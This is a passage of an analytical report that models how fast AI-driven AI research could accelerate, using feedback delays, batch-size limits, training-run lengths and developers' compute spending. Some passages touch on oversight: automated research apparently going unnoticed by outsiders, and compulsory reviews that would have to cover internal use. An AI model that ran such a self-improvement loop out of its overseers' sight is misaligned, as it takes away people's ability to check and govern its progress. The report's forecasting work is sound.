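The critical batch size grows with the amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier estimate that this size equals 22.91 · D^0.47 tokens, where D is now the total number of training tokens. For the 15.1 trillion tokens of the largest K2 model, the formula gives 36 million tokens, close to the 34 million the K2 Team chose (own arithmetic). The match may be partly luck, because the paper applies the formula only to runs of up to 152 billion tokens. At 34 million tokens a step, pretraining took about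 440,000 steps.

Because the exponent is below 1, larger runs still need more steps. Training on ten times as much text takes about 3.4 times as many steps (own arithmetic). *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the relationship between batch size and the number of steps changes with the amount of training text but hardly changes with model size. A method that learns as much from less text would therefore shorten a run more reliably than one that learns as much with a smaller model.

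Developers can also change the batch size during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the critical batch size rises as training goes on. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with small batches at first, enlarged them along the way, and got a slightly better result than the original run with 43% fewer steps.

### Communication between chips

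Each step also takes some minimum time, because the data pass through the layers one after another and the chips in a large cluster have to exchange results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the delay at about 9 millionths of a second for each matrix multiplication, including communication. In their simplified model, they count four successive multiplications per layer in each step. For the K2 model, with 61 layers and 440,000 steps, the delays add up to only 16 minutes (own arithmetic).

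No real cluster could train the model that fast, because moving data between and inside chips becomes the bottleneck much earlier. For three-month runs on Nvidia's H100 chips, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that data movement starts to leave the chips idle at around 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Runs of more than about 2 × 10³¹ operations can't finish in three months, however many chips the developer buys.

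In their formulas, the largest possible training run grows with the square of its duration. The shortest possible duration therefore grows with the square root of the run's size (this report's calculation).

| Computation in the run | Shortest run with chips mostly busy | Shortest run with chips mostly idle |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 6 days | 5 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 20 days | 15 hours |
| 10²⁸ | 64 days | 2 days |
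| 10²⁹ | 200 days | 6 days |

The last row shows the size that Forethought assumes for the first AI able to do all AI research, with a 100-day training run. By these estimates, H100 chips couldn't complete that run efficiently, though newer hardware might.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think their estimates could be off by a factor of 10 to 100 in computation, or 3 to 10 in time. The estimates depend most on the batch size. They assume a batch of about 4 million tokens, but the K2 Team used more than eight times as many. They also assume the critical batch size grows slowly with the size of the run. If it grows as fast as researchers at DeepSeek found, the limit for efficient three-month runs rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations, and the times in the middle column fall by a factor of almost 400. The exponent of 0.47 lies between these two assumptions. Better hardware helps less, because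 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that the delays can fall by more than a factor of ten with anything like current technology.

Today's physical limits therefore allow runs much shorter than three months, at least up to about 10²⁷ operations, if the developer has enough chips. But a developer that reaches the limit has to cut the computation to a quarter to halve the length of a run, because the shortest possible duration falls only with the square root of the computation. That takes two doublings of efficiency instead of one. By Forethought's way of counting, N = 5 then becomes 7 instead of 6, and the delay is 40% instead of 20%.

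### Practice tasks, experiments and testing

More chips do little to shorten some other parts of the wait. In reinforcement learning, the model has to finish a task before training can reward the result. In an invented example where each attempt takes eight hours and the model needs 100 rounds of attempts and adjustments, the rounds take about 33 days however many attempts run side by side. Developers can overlap the rounds by letting some attempts continue with slightly outdated weights, but each attempt still takes eight hours. Faster inference would shorten attempts that consist mostly of the model's own work, but it wouldn't help much when the task is to run an experiment that takes hours.

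This part of the wait could get longer even as pretraining takes less time. As models become more capable, developers have reason to train them on longer tasks, which are common in AI research.

Developers also need to test a new method before risking a large run on it, as the K2 Team did with its batch size. Many trials can run at once, but a trial that depends on an earlier result has to wait. Finished models also need testing and a security review. The feedback loop continues once a model starts working on the developer's own research, which can be long before its public release. The gap between two releases can therefore overstate the wait.

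Checking can also lag behind discovery. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced, and three were withdrawn the next day because of a sign error. AI research has the same problem if AI systems propose improvements faster than anyone can confirm them.

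The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how short the wait for a new model can become. Forethought puts the gap between frontier models at one to two years, of which training takes about three months. If a cycle consists of 15 months of research followed by three months of training and testing, and AI speeds up only the research, the cycle can shrink from 18 months to just over three, making progress at most six times as fast (own example). When research and training overlap, the limit is less strict, but each new model still arrives at least three months after its methods were chosen.

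### What a minimum wait does to acceleration

A fixed wait still rules out infinite efficiency at a finite date even when progress isn't smooth. Li and colleagues prove this for a version of the growth equation in which improvements arrive at random moments.

A minimum wait makes little difference while efficiency doubles slowly. Burtsev gives an approximate formula for how fast a small lead grows when the feedback is only slightly stronger than it needs to be:

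s ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

The wait τ appears only in the denominator, and it halves the growth of the lead when vσRτ = 1. In the growth equation σR equals λ, so with λ = 1 this happens when the wait is 1/v, or 1.44 doubling times (own derivation). Shortening a wait that is already much shorter than this barely increases the growth of the lead, but halving a much longer wait nearly doubles it.

The table shows when a minimum wait starts to matter. It assumes that a developer keeps the wait at about one doubling time for as long as it can, and that efficiency triples every year before AI takes over the research. With λ = 1, β = 2/3 and runs that shorten in step with progress, the pace of progress doubles after every six doublings of efficiency (own calculation). In the last column, progress immediately becomes eight times as fast when AI takes over the research, which is the median jump in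 Forethought's simulation.

| Minimum wait | Pace at which it starts to matter | Growth in efficiency by then, if AI takes over at today's pace | Growth in efficiency by then, if the pace jumps eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2.6 times today's | 280-fold | None |
| 30 days | 7.7 times today's | 200,000-fold | None |
| 13.3 days | 17 times today's | 27 million-fold | 100-fold |

If AI takes over AI research without a jump in pace, a minimum wait of a month hardly matters. It would slow progress only after efficiency had grown 200,000-fold, and efficiency would probably reach its ceiling before then. After an eightfold jump, the same minimum slows the loop from the first day, and the pace can then rise by at most a factor of r with each wait. The shortest possible wait is therefore of little use to forecasters unless they can also estimate how fast progress will be when AI takes over.

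Governments or developers could also deliberately set a minimum wait. The possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement that Ord lists include enforced pauses and limits on how much capability may rise in a month. A compulsory review between the end of training and a model's first use would lengthen the loop as a slow training run does, and smarter AI researchers couldn't shorten it. The review would have to cover use inside the company, because otherwise the developer could immediately use the new model to develop its successor.

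## How can one model cover both cases and the shift between them?

Developers use fast improvements, such as cheaper inference, alongside slow ones, such as new architectures. Forethought simulated its two cases in separate spreadsheets, but a single equation can cover both if it splits the feedback from better AI to faster research into an immediate part and a part delayed until the next model.

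### An equation with two speeds

Let the transferable share φ be the part of the feedback that acts at once, and let the rest arrive after the feedback delay τ. The growth equation becomes (own extension)

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(φλ) · A(t−τ)^((1−φ)λ) · A(t)^(1−β)

Setting φ = 0 gives the pure delay equation, and φ = 1 gives the immediate case. If efficiency has grown 16-fold by now and had grown 4-fold one delay ago, then with φ = 0.5 the AI researchers work as if it had grown 8-fold (√16 · √4).

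The equation multiplies the two parts because research labour is roughly the number of copies of the model times the ability of each copy. Adding the parts would describe two separate workforces that can replace each other. The fast workforce would then eventually do nearly all the research, and if r is above 1, efficiency would reach infinity at a finite date however small φ is. Where multiplication is right, that explosion is an artifact of adding the parts.

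The growth of a small lead ξ follows as it did for Burtsev's equation, except that part of the benefit now comes from the present lead:

dξ/dt = −vβ · ξ(t) + vλ · [φ · ξ(t) + (1−φ) · ξ(t−τ)]

Here v is the current pace of progress. If the lead grows at a steady rate s, dividing by vβ gives

1 + s/(vβ) = r · [φ + (1−φ) · e^(−sτ)]

At the threshold s is zero, the bracket equals 1 for any φ and τ, and the condition is r = 1 as before. When research is very fast, the term s/(vβ) becomes negligible, and solving for s gives the ceiling on the growth of a lead:

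s = (1/τ) · ln[r(1−φ) / (1−φr)]

This holds as long as φr is below 1. For r = 1.5 and a three-month delay, the shortest time in which a lead can double is 5.1 months if all of the feedback is delayed, and 1.9 months if half of it acts at once (φ = 1/2). Once φ reaches 2/3, φr is no longer below 1, and the delay no longer limits how fast a lead can double.

The table shows how many months a small lead takes to double at various speeds, with λ = 1, β = 2/3 and τ = 3 months (own calculation).

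| Pace of progress | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 2/3 | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency triples every year | 29 | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| 10 times that pace | 7.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 times that pace | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Limit as the pace rises further | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the pace in the top row, φ hardly matters. At 100 times that pace, the first and last columns differ by more than a factor of 20.

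### Why the ceiling disappears at φ = 1/r

Collecting the two powers of A(t) in the mixed equation gives

dA/dt = c · A(t−τ)^((1−φ)λ) · A(t)^(1−(β−φλ))

This is the pure delay equation again, with (1−φ)λ in place of λ and β − φλ in place of β. The fast feedback cancels part of the effect of ideas getting harder to find, so progress behaves as if ideas got harder more slowly. The ratio of the two new exponents is

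r′ = r(1−φ) / (1−φr)

which is the expression inside the logarithm above. With r = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, r′ is 3. The pace can then rise threefold with each delay instead of 1.5-fold.

The same substitution also applies to the calculation by Li and colleagues. They found that with r = 1.386 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If half of the feedback acted immediately, the logarithm would double every 2.6 months, by my calculation.

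At φ = 1/r, the fast feedback cancels the hardening. Above that point, each discovery helps the next one more than it hinders it, so the fast part of the loop can accelerate before any successor arrives. Efficiency then reaches infinity at a finite date, even though τ stays fixed. Li and colleagues point out that their proof against this outcome doesn't cover systems with an additional immediate channel.

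The next table repeats the earlier example, with a starting pace that would double efficiency in 30 days and a delay of 90 days (own calculation, λ = 1 and β = 2/3).

| φ | Day on which efficiency has grown 1,000-fold | Day on which it becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 393 | Never |
| 0.5 | 262 | Never |
| 2/3 | 214 | Never |
| 0.8 | 174 | About 238 |
| 1 | 117 | 130 |

The middle column changes gradually, while the last column switches from "never" to a date. That switch concerns only what happens in the limit, after efficiency has grown by a factor that may be impossible for any real technology. Forecasts of the first thousandfold gain are similar for φ = 0.6 and φ = 0.7.

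The abruptness also depends on assuming that the fast part has no delay. Even a new prompt takes time to write and test. If the fast part has a short delay, there is a ceiling on how fast a lead can grow for every φ. The table gives the shortest time in which a lead can double, in days, with r = 1.5 and a slow delay of three months (own calculation).

| Delay of the fast part | φ = 0.5 | φ = 2/3 | φ = 0.8 |
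|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | 59 | 23 | 4 |
| 13.3 days | 78 | 54 | 38 |

If the fast feedback has to pass through a step as long as the K2 Team's post-training (13.3 days), the ceiling changes smoothly as φ rises. With a one-day delay, it still falls steeply around φ = 2/3. Limits on the fast improvements would also make the change more gradual, because φ would fall as a developer used up those improvements.

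### When is a restart worthwhile?

The equation takes τ as given, but a developer decides when to start a new model. Suppose a training run has accumulated 100 units of effective compute and adds 1 a day. Researchers then find a recipe four times as efficient. A restarted run would start from zero and add 4 units a day.

If nothing transfers to the existing run, the continued run has 100 + *d* units after *d* days and the restarted run has 4*d*, so the restarted run overtakes it after 33 days. If a twofold gain transfers, the continued run adds 2 units a day and stays ahead for 50 days. If the whole fourfold gain transfers, both runs add 4 units a day and the restarted run never catches up.

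In general, if the run holds E units, the new recipe is *m* times as efficient and a *k*-fold gain transfers, the restart overtakes after (own derivation)

d = E / (m − k)

days. The size of the gain matters a great deal. With no transfer, a 20% gain takes 500 days to repay a restart, a doubling takes 100 and a tenfold gain takes 11. A developer would therefore add a small improvement to the existing model, however poorly it transfers, or save it for a successor that it planned to train anyway.

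Distilling the old model into the new one shortens the wait. Suppose this halves the training needed to match the old model, which amounts to a head start of 50 units by the time the new model catches up. Preparing the new run lengthens the wait. If tests and set-up take ten days, the restarted run has 4(*d* − 10) units. The table combines both effects for the fourfold recipe (own arithmetic with invented figures).

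| Conditions of the restart | Days to overtake, nothing transfers | Days to overtake, twofold gain transfers |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation, no preparation | 33 | 50 |
| Distillation | 17 | 25 |
| Ten days of preparation | 47 | 70 |
| Distillation and preparation | 30 | 45 |

With a head start worth a fraction δ of the old run and *h* days of preparation, the formula becomes

d = [(1−δ)E + mh] / (m − k)

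Distillation helps successors but doesn't raise φ, since the existing model gains nothing from it. In the mixed equation it shortens τ instead.

Converting the existing model is sometimes a third option. If conversion takes *x* days of training and then gives the full fourfold gain, the continued run has 100 + 4(*d* − *x*) units, which keeps it permanently ahead of a restart if *x* is below 25. DeepSeek's conversion to sparse attention took about 6% of the original number of training tokens, and a conversion that short would easily beat a restart. No conversion is known for changes like the one from LSTMs to Transformers.

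A developer whose models do research needs a restarted run to do more than overtake the continued run, because it must also make up for the research lost in the meantime. In the example without transfer, the old model stops improving when the chips move to the new run, and the new model is no better than the old one until day 25. If copies of the models from both runs could do research at any time, the restarted run would overtake the continued run on day 33, but the developer would recover the lost research only around day 54 (own calculation, averaging effective compute on a logarithmic scale).

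### Four ways to represent a shift

The first AI systems that do research might mostly tune prompts and kernels, and later ones might design architectures. φ would then change with the kind of research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making inference faster, and less with architectures. They also show why this uneven help can produce a temporary spurt. If the costs of two necessary processes add up and AI improves only one of them, that process soon accounts for little of the total cost, so improving it further makes little difference.

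Suppose that the fast and slow parts each start as half of the cost. After the fast part improves twofold, fourfold and eightfold, its share of the remaining cost falls to a third, a fifth and a ninth. If φ equals that share, with r = 1.5 and a three-month delay, the shortest doubling time of a lead rises from 1.9 months to 3.0, 3.9 and 4.4 (own example). The loop therefore depends more on successor models as the fast improvements run out. This version fits a period of refinement well, but it needs a separate assumption about when a new architecture makes more fast improvements possible.

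A spread of delays avoids the division into fast and slow. The feedback loops that Ord lists range from seconds to decades, the longest being the development of a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. If a share *w* of the feedback arrives after each delay, the ceiling is the value of s at which

r · (sum of all w · e^(−sτ)) = 1

Near the threshold, only the average delay matters, but at high speed the short delays matter most. For example, if the delays average three months but follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and a few are very long, a lead can double in 4.2 months instead of 5.1 (own calculation). But the modeller has to choose a whole distribution, and nobody has measured one.

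Burtsev's extension to several developers also gives each link between them its own delay. Improvements made in one laboratory later raise the productivity of others through publications, shared software or staff who move. These links can affect whether research accelerates at all, as well as how fast. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work and 0.3 from the other's, neither could accelerate alone, but together they could, with a combined number of 1.1 (own example using Burtsev's formula).

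If developers shorten their runs as progress speeds up, τ has to change too. A simple rule is to set τ to the time efficiency takes to double, with a minimum of, say, 30 days. The modeller must then also reduce the compute in each run, because otherwise the model includes the benefit of a shorter wait without the loss of compute. If τ rises by more than a day per day, the date t − τ moves backwards, and the equation removes improvements from systems that already have them. The modeller can prevent this by using the best workforce reached so far.

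The last option is a switch at a capability threshold. This fits the idea that AI systems might at some point learn to convert models between architectures, or to keep learning without harming earlier skills. The switch can follow a smooth curve, like the one Burtsev uses for the fraction of AI's potential gains that survives development. Unlike φ, which determines when feedback arrives, this fraction determines how much arrives. In his simulations it starts at one half and rises towards one as capability grows.

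If φ jumps from 0 to 0.5 when efficiency has grown fourfold during the last delay, research labour immediately doubles from A(t−τ) to 2A(t−τ). This is correct if the developer can apply the technique that raised φ to improvements already waiting for a successor model. If not, each improvement should keep the φ that applied when researchers found it.

A forecaster can combine these options because they apply to different questions. For the next few years, a changing φ and a chosen τ seem the most useful pair, because both correspond to decisions that developers already make. A capability switch is harder to justify, because its date would determine much of the forecast and there is little evidence for choosing any particular date.

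### A simulation with updates, restarts and successors

A smooth equation leaves out the moments when a developer starts training a new model or starts using one. The following procedure, which is this report's own design, includes those moments. It separates gains that take effect immediately, gains that the current run can use in further training, and gains that need a new run.

```
now = 1        # gains that act at once
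new = 1        # efficiency of the best recipe for a new run
old = 1        # efficiency of the recipe in the current run
E = 100        # effective compute of the current run
W = 100        # effective compute of the model doing research

each day:
    labour = now * W / 100
    g = c * labour^λ * (now * new)^(-β)
    now = now * exp(p * g)
    new = new * exp((1 - p) * g)
    old = old * exp(q * (1 - p) * g)

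    if no restart is in preparation:
        E = E + a * old
        if new > old:
            d = (E - δ*W + a*h*new) / (a * (new - old))
            if d < H:
                E = δ * W
                old = new
                prepare the new run for h days

    every P days:
        W = larger of W and the value of E from P days ago
```

A share p of each gain takes effect immediately, and p has the same role as φ. A share q of the remainder reaches the current run through further training. Each day of training adds *a* units at the original efficiency, and the developer restarts if the new run would overtake the current one within H days. After a restart, the old model keeps doing research until a post-trained copy of the new model is better. Post-training takes time P.

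The procedure can be checked against known cases. It gives the immediate case when p = 1 and there is no further training, and nearly the online case when p = 0, q = 1 and P = 1. If *a* = 0.5, *c* = 0.025, λ = 1 and β = 2/3, which match Forethought's starting values, efficiency should run away after about 120 days in the immediate case and 454 days in the online case. When p = q = 0, improvements reach the workforce only through restarts, apart from the benefit of training the old model for longer.

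If efficiency grows at a rate g and nothing transfers, the horizon H must be shorter than 1/g days, which is also the best length for a training run. A developer that accepts every restart that would put it ahead within 1/g days will keep restarting and never finish a model. If H is half that limit and there is no distillation or preparation, each run lasts about 1.26/g days. For example, if efficiency doubles every 30 days, H is 22 days and runs last 54 days (own derivation).

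Daily steps also become too coarse when efficiency doubles within a few days. A spreadsheet then shows very large numbers where the equation's solution has already reached infinity. Li and colleagues solve their delay equation on a logarithmic scale with steps of a thousandth of a month, then vary the step size to check that the results hardly change.

### What changes the threshold and what changes only the speed

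Whether progress accelerates still depends only on r, the ratio of λ to β. The pace v, the delay τ, the share φ, distillation and restart costs change how fast a lead grows, and φ also determines whether a fixed delay sets a ceiling.

This division assumes that every slow improvement eventually reaches a successor. If only a fraction χ (chi) of them does, the condition becomes (own derivation)

r · [φ + χ(1−φ)] > 1

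With r = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, progress still accelerates if half of the slow improvements get through, because the left side is 1.125, which is above 1. If only 30% get through, the left side falls to 0.975 and acceleration stops. If no successor arrives, progress accelerates only if φr is above 1, which is also the condition for removing the ceiling. A rule that blocks successors therefore changes the threshold for acceleration, but a rule that only delays them does not.

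Li and colleagues show that moving a fixed share of AI researchers to other work, such as safety, only postpones the acceleration. Increasing that share as capability rises can end it. With r = 1.386, growth slows to exponential if the diverted share reaches 47% when capability has grown tenfold and 85% when it has grown a thousandfold. Using more chips for research speeds up progress but doesn't change the threshold, unless it also changes how strongly research responds to better AI.

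### Where data can't separate φ from r

The mixed equation turns into a pure delay equation with different exponents, so the two can produce exactly the same history of efficiency. For example, λ = 1, β = 2/3 and φ = 0.5 give the same path as λ = 1/2, β = 1/6 and no immediate feedback, even though the returns r are 1.5 in the first case and 3 in the second. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases from efficiency data alone, however long or precise the record is (own derivation).

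While progress is slow, φ is also hard to separate from τ. Near the threshold, a lead grows at approximately

s ≈ v(λ−β) / (1 + vλ(1−φ)τ)

so only the product (1−φ)τ matters. With r = 1.5 and efficiency tripling every year, a lead doubles in 28 to 29 months whether no feedback transfers and the delay is three months, half transfers and the delay is six, or two thirds transfers and the delay is nine. At very high speed, the shortest doubling times are 5.1 months, 3.8 months and zero.

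Separating φ from r takes evidence from outside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, a method that works when people do most of the research. If r came from that period and r′ from a later one in which AI did the research, φ would follow:

φ = (r′ − r) / [r(r′ − 1)]

This assumes that AI labour has the same returns as human labour. It also magnifies errors. If r′ were 3, the central estimates in Chan and colleagues' paper, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, would put φ anywhere from 0.75 to 0.29 (own arithmetic).

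Even recognising acceleration takes time. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every discovery, knows the starting rate, and has to distinguish steady progress from one known pattern of acceleration with at most a 5% chance of error. If each discovery doubles efficiency, the observer needs nine discoveries, which take 17.3 months on average and leave 1.7 months before efficiency becomes infinite. If each adds 1%, the observer needs 130 discoveries, which take 6.6 months and leave 10. The calculation assumes no feedback delay. Estimating φ and τ as well would take more data than this yes-or-no test.

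The productivity of AI researchers would be more informative than how efficiency changes over time. Suppose that efficiency grows eightfold between one model and the next, with λ = 1. If all improvements take effect only in the next model, research output at a given level of difficulty jumps eightfold on the day that model starts work. With φ = 0.5, output rises gradually by a factor of 2.8 before that day and then jumps by another factor of 2.8 (own example). A developer could look for such jumps in its own records. An outsider would also need to know how many copies were running, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what developers spend on inference for research.

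## Which assumption fits the way frontier models are built now?

None of the three assumptions fits on its own. Developers change prompts and tools within days, release several successive models that probably share one pretrained base, and start training a new base much less often. It is hard to say how often, because the leading companies publish little about which models were built from which. Chan and colleagues write that direct evidence is lacking on how much slow processes, especially training runs, could hold back AI progress.

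### Training runs have been getting longer

Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It used 38 models, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Longer runs had supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. (Among notable AI models of every kind since 2010, leaving out those fine-tuned from an existing base, Epoch AI found growth of only 1.2-fold a year.)

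On this trend, runs would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI calculates that 8.6 months is the best length for a run. Working backwards from May 2027 gives a typical frontier run of 4.6 months in July 2025 and about 7 months in October 2026 (own arithmetic). The second figure extends the trend by more than a year, and developers may have stopped lengthening their runs and added chips instead, by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several clusters. Chan and colleagues' figure of three months or more for a run rests on this same estimate.

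Most public information about how long individual models were trained, and on what hardware, is guesswork. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, probably from May to September 2024. It based the cluster size on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and an outside estimate.

If training runs now last seven months, the original run of 100 days used in Forethought's spreadsheets is too short. Changing only this value to seven months in the two online equations raises the time to infinity from 454 days to about 630 days (own calculation).

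### Releases come faster than that

Releases can be close together, as they were for the first few reasoning models to set a new record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

| Model | Developer | Released | Index score | Days since the developer's previous record in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 136.6 | – |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 96 |
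| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 31, 2025 | 144.6 | – |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 147.1 | 120 |

A more recent gap is even shorter. *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (Reuters, September 2026) reported a launch 60 days after the ARC Prize Foundation published its test results for the previous version in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Anthropic said the new version cut the cost per task by about 40%, partly through a lower price and partly through better efficiency, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

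Going by Epoch AI's trend, sixty days is too short for a frontier pretraining run, but that doesn't prove the two models share a base. A company can train several models at once and can start a new base long before the previous model comes out. Forethought's older figure of one to two years between frontier models probably fits new bases better than releases.

### Which releases share a base model?

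DeepSeek states that it built V3.2 by converting a finished predecessor. For OpenAI's models, the claims come mostly from outsiders. To estimate what OpenAI spent on training, Epoch AI assumed that the company had made o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and the December 2024 preview of o3 by further training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It allowed between 1% and 30% of the base model's computation for this training, and between 1% and 100% for other updates of GPT-4o, such as image generation. The upper limit for those other updates, as much computation as a whole new model, shows how little outsiders can tell.

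If the presumption is right and the o3 released in April 2025 was built on the same base as its preview, OpenAI gained 4.4 index points in 120 days without a new base, or about 13 points a year (own arithmetic). Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, and non-reasoning models by only 6. Developers make reasoning models mainly by post-training, so much of the recent progress seems to be of a kind that they could add to an existing base. The comparison overstates this somewhat, because developers have put most of their effort into reasoning models since then.

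Epoch AI also inferred that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had scaled up post-training on a smaller model. Scaling up post-training on a larger model would have taken more time, and OpenAI was probably under too much market pressure to wait. If that is correct, OpenAI chose a shorter feedback delay over a larger base model. Epoch AI expected the choice to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

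Training cut-off dates are a weaker clue to whether two releases share a base. The cut-off is the date after which a model has little information about the world. Two releases with the same cut-off may well share a base, but a developer can also train two separate bases on the same text. A later cut-off doesn't prove that the base is new, because mid-training can add recent text to an old one.

Similar behaviour is even weaker evidence that two models share weights. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) mentions a finding that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this very weak evidence that Z.ai trained on Claude's answers, since AI-written text from the web could have the same effect. The two models would not share any weights in either case.

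### Do models learn while they are in use?

A model that changed its own weights every day while doing research would nearly fit the immediate assumption, but frontier developers have documented little of this kind. Deployed models clearly do learn within a task, from the text in front of them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes this in-context learning as needing far less data than training, but still badly flawed. The paper predicts large improvements only during a software intelligence explosion.

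Models can also learn little from customers at present. Forethought notes that AI companies win business by promising never to train on a customer's data. Nothing similar stops a developer from training on its own research work, which it can observe in full. Continual learning might therefore appear inside AI companies well before the public sees it (own inference), and it would also matter most for the feedback loop there.

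### Final runs take a small part of the computation

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu made the same estimate for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026.

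| Developer | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training computation Denain and Wu had to guess. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the calculations performed than of the spending.

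More recent figures for Anthropic are less detailed, because the filing does not separate spending on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware estimates that these three made up at least 66% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

These shares make cost an unlikely reason for avoiding new base models. OpenAI's final training runs for a whole year of releases took a tenth of its research compute. The bigger obstacles are probably the months a run takes and the large cluster it occupies.

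The shares also don't match Forethought's online spreadsheet, in which half of the chips continue training the main model. If only 10% did, and 90% did research, the time to infinity would rise from 454 days to about 645 (own calculation, with the same two equations). An even split is close to the best fixed one. Developers' current split would be far from the best one for a fast loop, though they could change it once AI does the research.

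### Adding up the feedback delay

After finding an improvement, researchers have to confirm that it works at scale, wait for a training run that can use it, train the new model, test it, and give it to the people and AI systems doing research. The table adds up the weeks these stages take for three kinds of improvement (own estimate).

| Stage | New prompt or tool | Post-training method | Method that needs a new base |
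|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming that it works at scale | Under 1 | 1–4 | 4–13 |
| Waiting for the next run to start | 0 | 0–4 | 0–26 |
| Pretraining | 0 | 0 | 13–30 |
| Post-training | 0 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Testing and internal release | Under 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Total | Under 2 | 4–14 | 20–75 |

Only a few of these entries are based on evidence, and the rest are guesses. The 13 weeks of pretraining come from the low estimate for GPT-4.5, the 30 weeks from Epoch AI's trend, and the lower figure for post-training from the 13.3 days that the K2 Team needed. The highest total is probably too high, since an improvement would have to face the longest delay at every stage to reach it, and developers can overlap some stages, for instance by testing a model while it is still training. A better data mixture doesn't fit the table well, because developers can introduce it during a run.

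Most of the calculations in earlier sections used a delay of three months, which is near the upper end for post-training and well below the minimum for a new base model. With r = 1.5, a small lead takes at least 1.7 times the delay to double. That minimum is 7 to 24 weeks if all feedback goes through post-training, and eight months to two and a half years if all of it needs new base models (own arithmetic). The range that applies depends mostly on how much more research ability developers can get out of an existing base model.

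### Release dates are a poor guide to the delay

AI companies use new systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that much of AI research could become automated without outsiders noticing, and note that a developer can use an improved system for research almost immediately. The public may wait much longer. According to Epoch AI's dates, GPT-4.5 came out about five months after its training ended. OpenAI showed a version of o3 in December 2024 and released the model the following April. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026 (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026). The model was still in its evaluation period in October, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

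To correct for this, Denain and Wu match each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, and Epoch AI made a similar allowance for OpenAI. A quarter is a reasonable average for adding up a year's spending, but it is too coarse for measuring τ because the correction is about as long as the delay itself.

Gaps between releases can also understate the delay. This happens with a new architecture when several releases in between use the same old base.

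### Waiting for training data about new methods

A model trained with a new method doesn't necessarily understand that method. This could add another delay, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Today's models know the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code, most of them written by people. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet. AI might then be as good as human researchers at working with existing methods but worse than them at working with methods it invented.

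Forethought doubts that adding a write-up of each discovery to the next model's training data would help much, because current training needs many varied examples to teach one idea. Somebody, presumably the AI, would first have to produce many examples of the new method in use, and models often learn less from synthetic text of this kind than from human text. The problem disappears once AI can learn from as few examples as people need, but Forethought doesn't expect that until late in the intelligence explosion.

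The second difficulty is improving data quality. So far developers have done this by filtering out bad text and paying experts for good demonstrations. Those methods stop working above the level of the best human experts. Beyond that level, AI has to construct better examples than any that exist, using a lot of computation to think each one through. It can do this where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Forethought also concedes that data in many areas are already close to the human level. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, this difficulty probably has only a small effect.

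Forethought concludes that data will slow an intelligence explosion but won't stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if data made the process take more than twice as long. It reasons that data slows each step by about the same proportion, so even if every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. The delay equation is consistent with this, because a longer delay doesn't change the threshold.

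The weak point is the assumption that later methods will need the same number of examples as earlier ones. Forethought has no measurements to support it, and later methods might need far more because they would be further from anything people have written about. Developers might also pass over a promising method because teaching it would take too long. The improvement would then never reach a successor, and losses of that kind do move the threshold.

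### Pauses that have nothing to do with engineering

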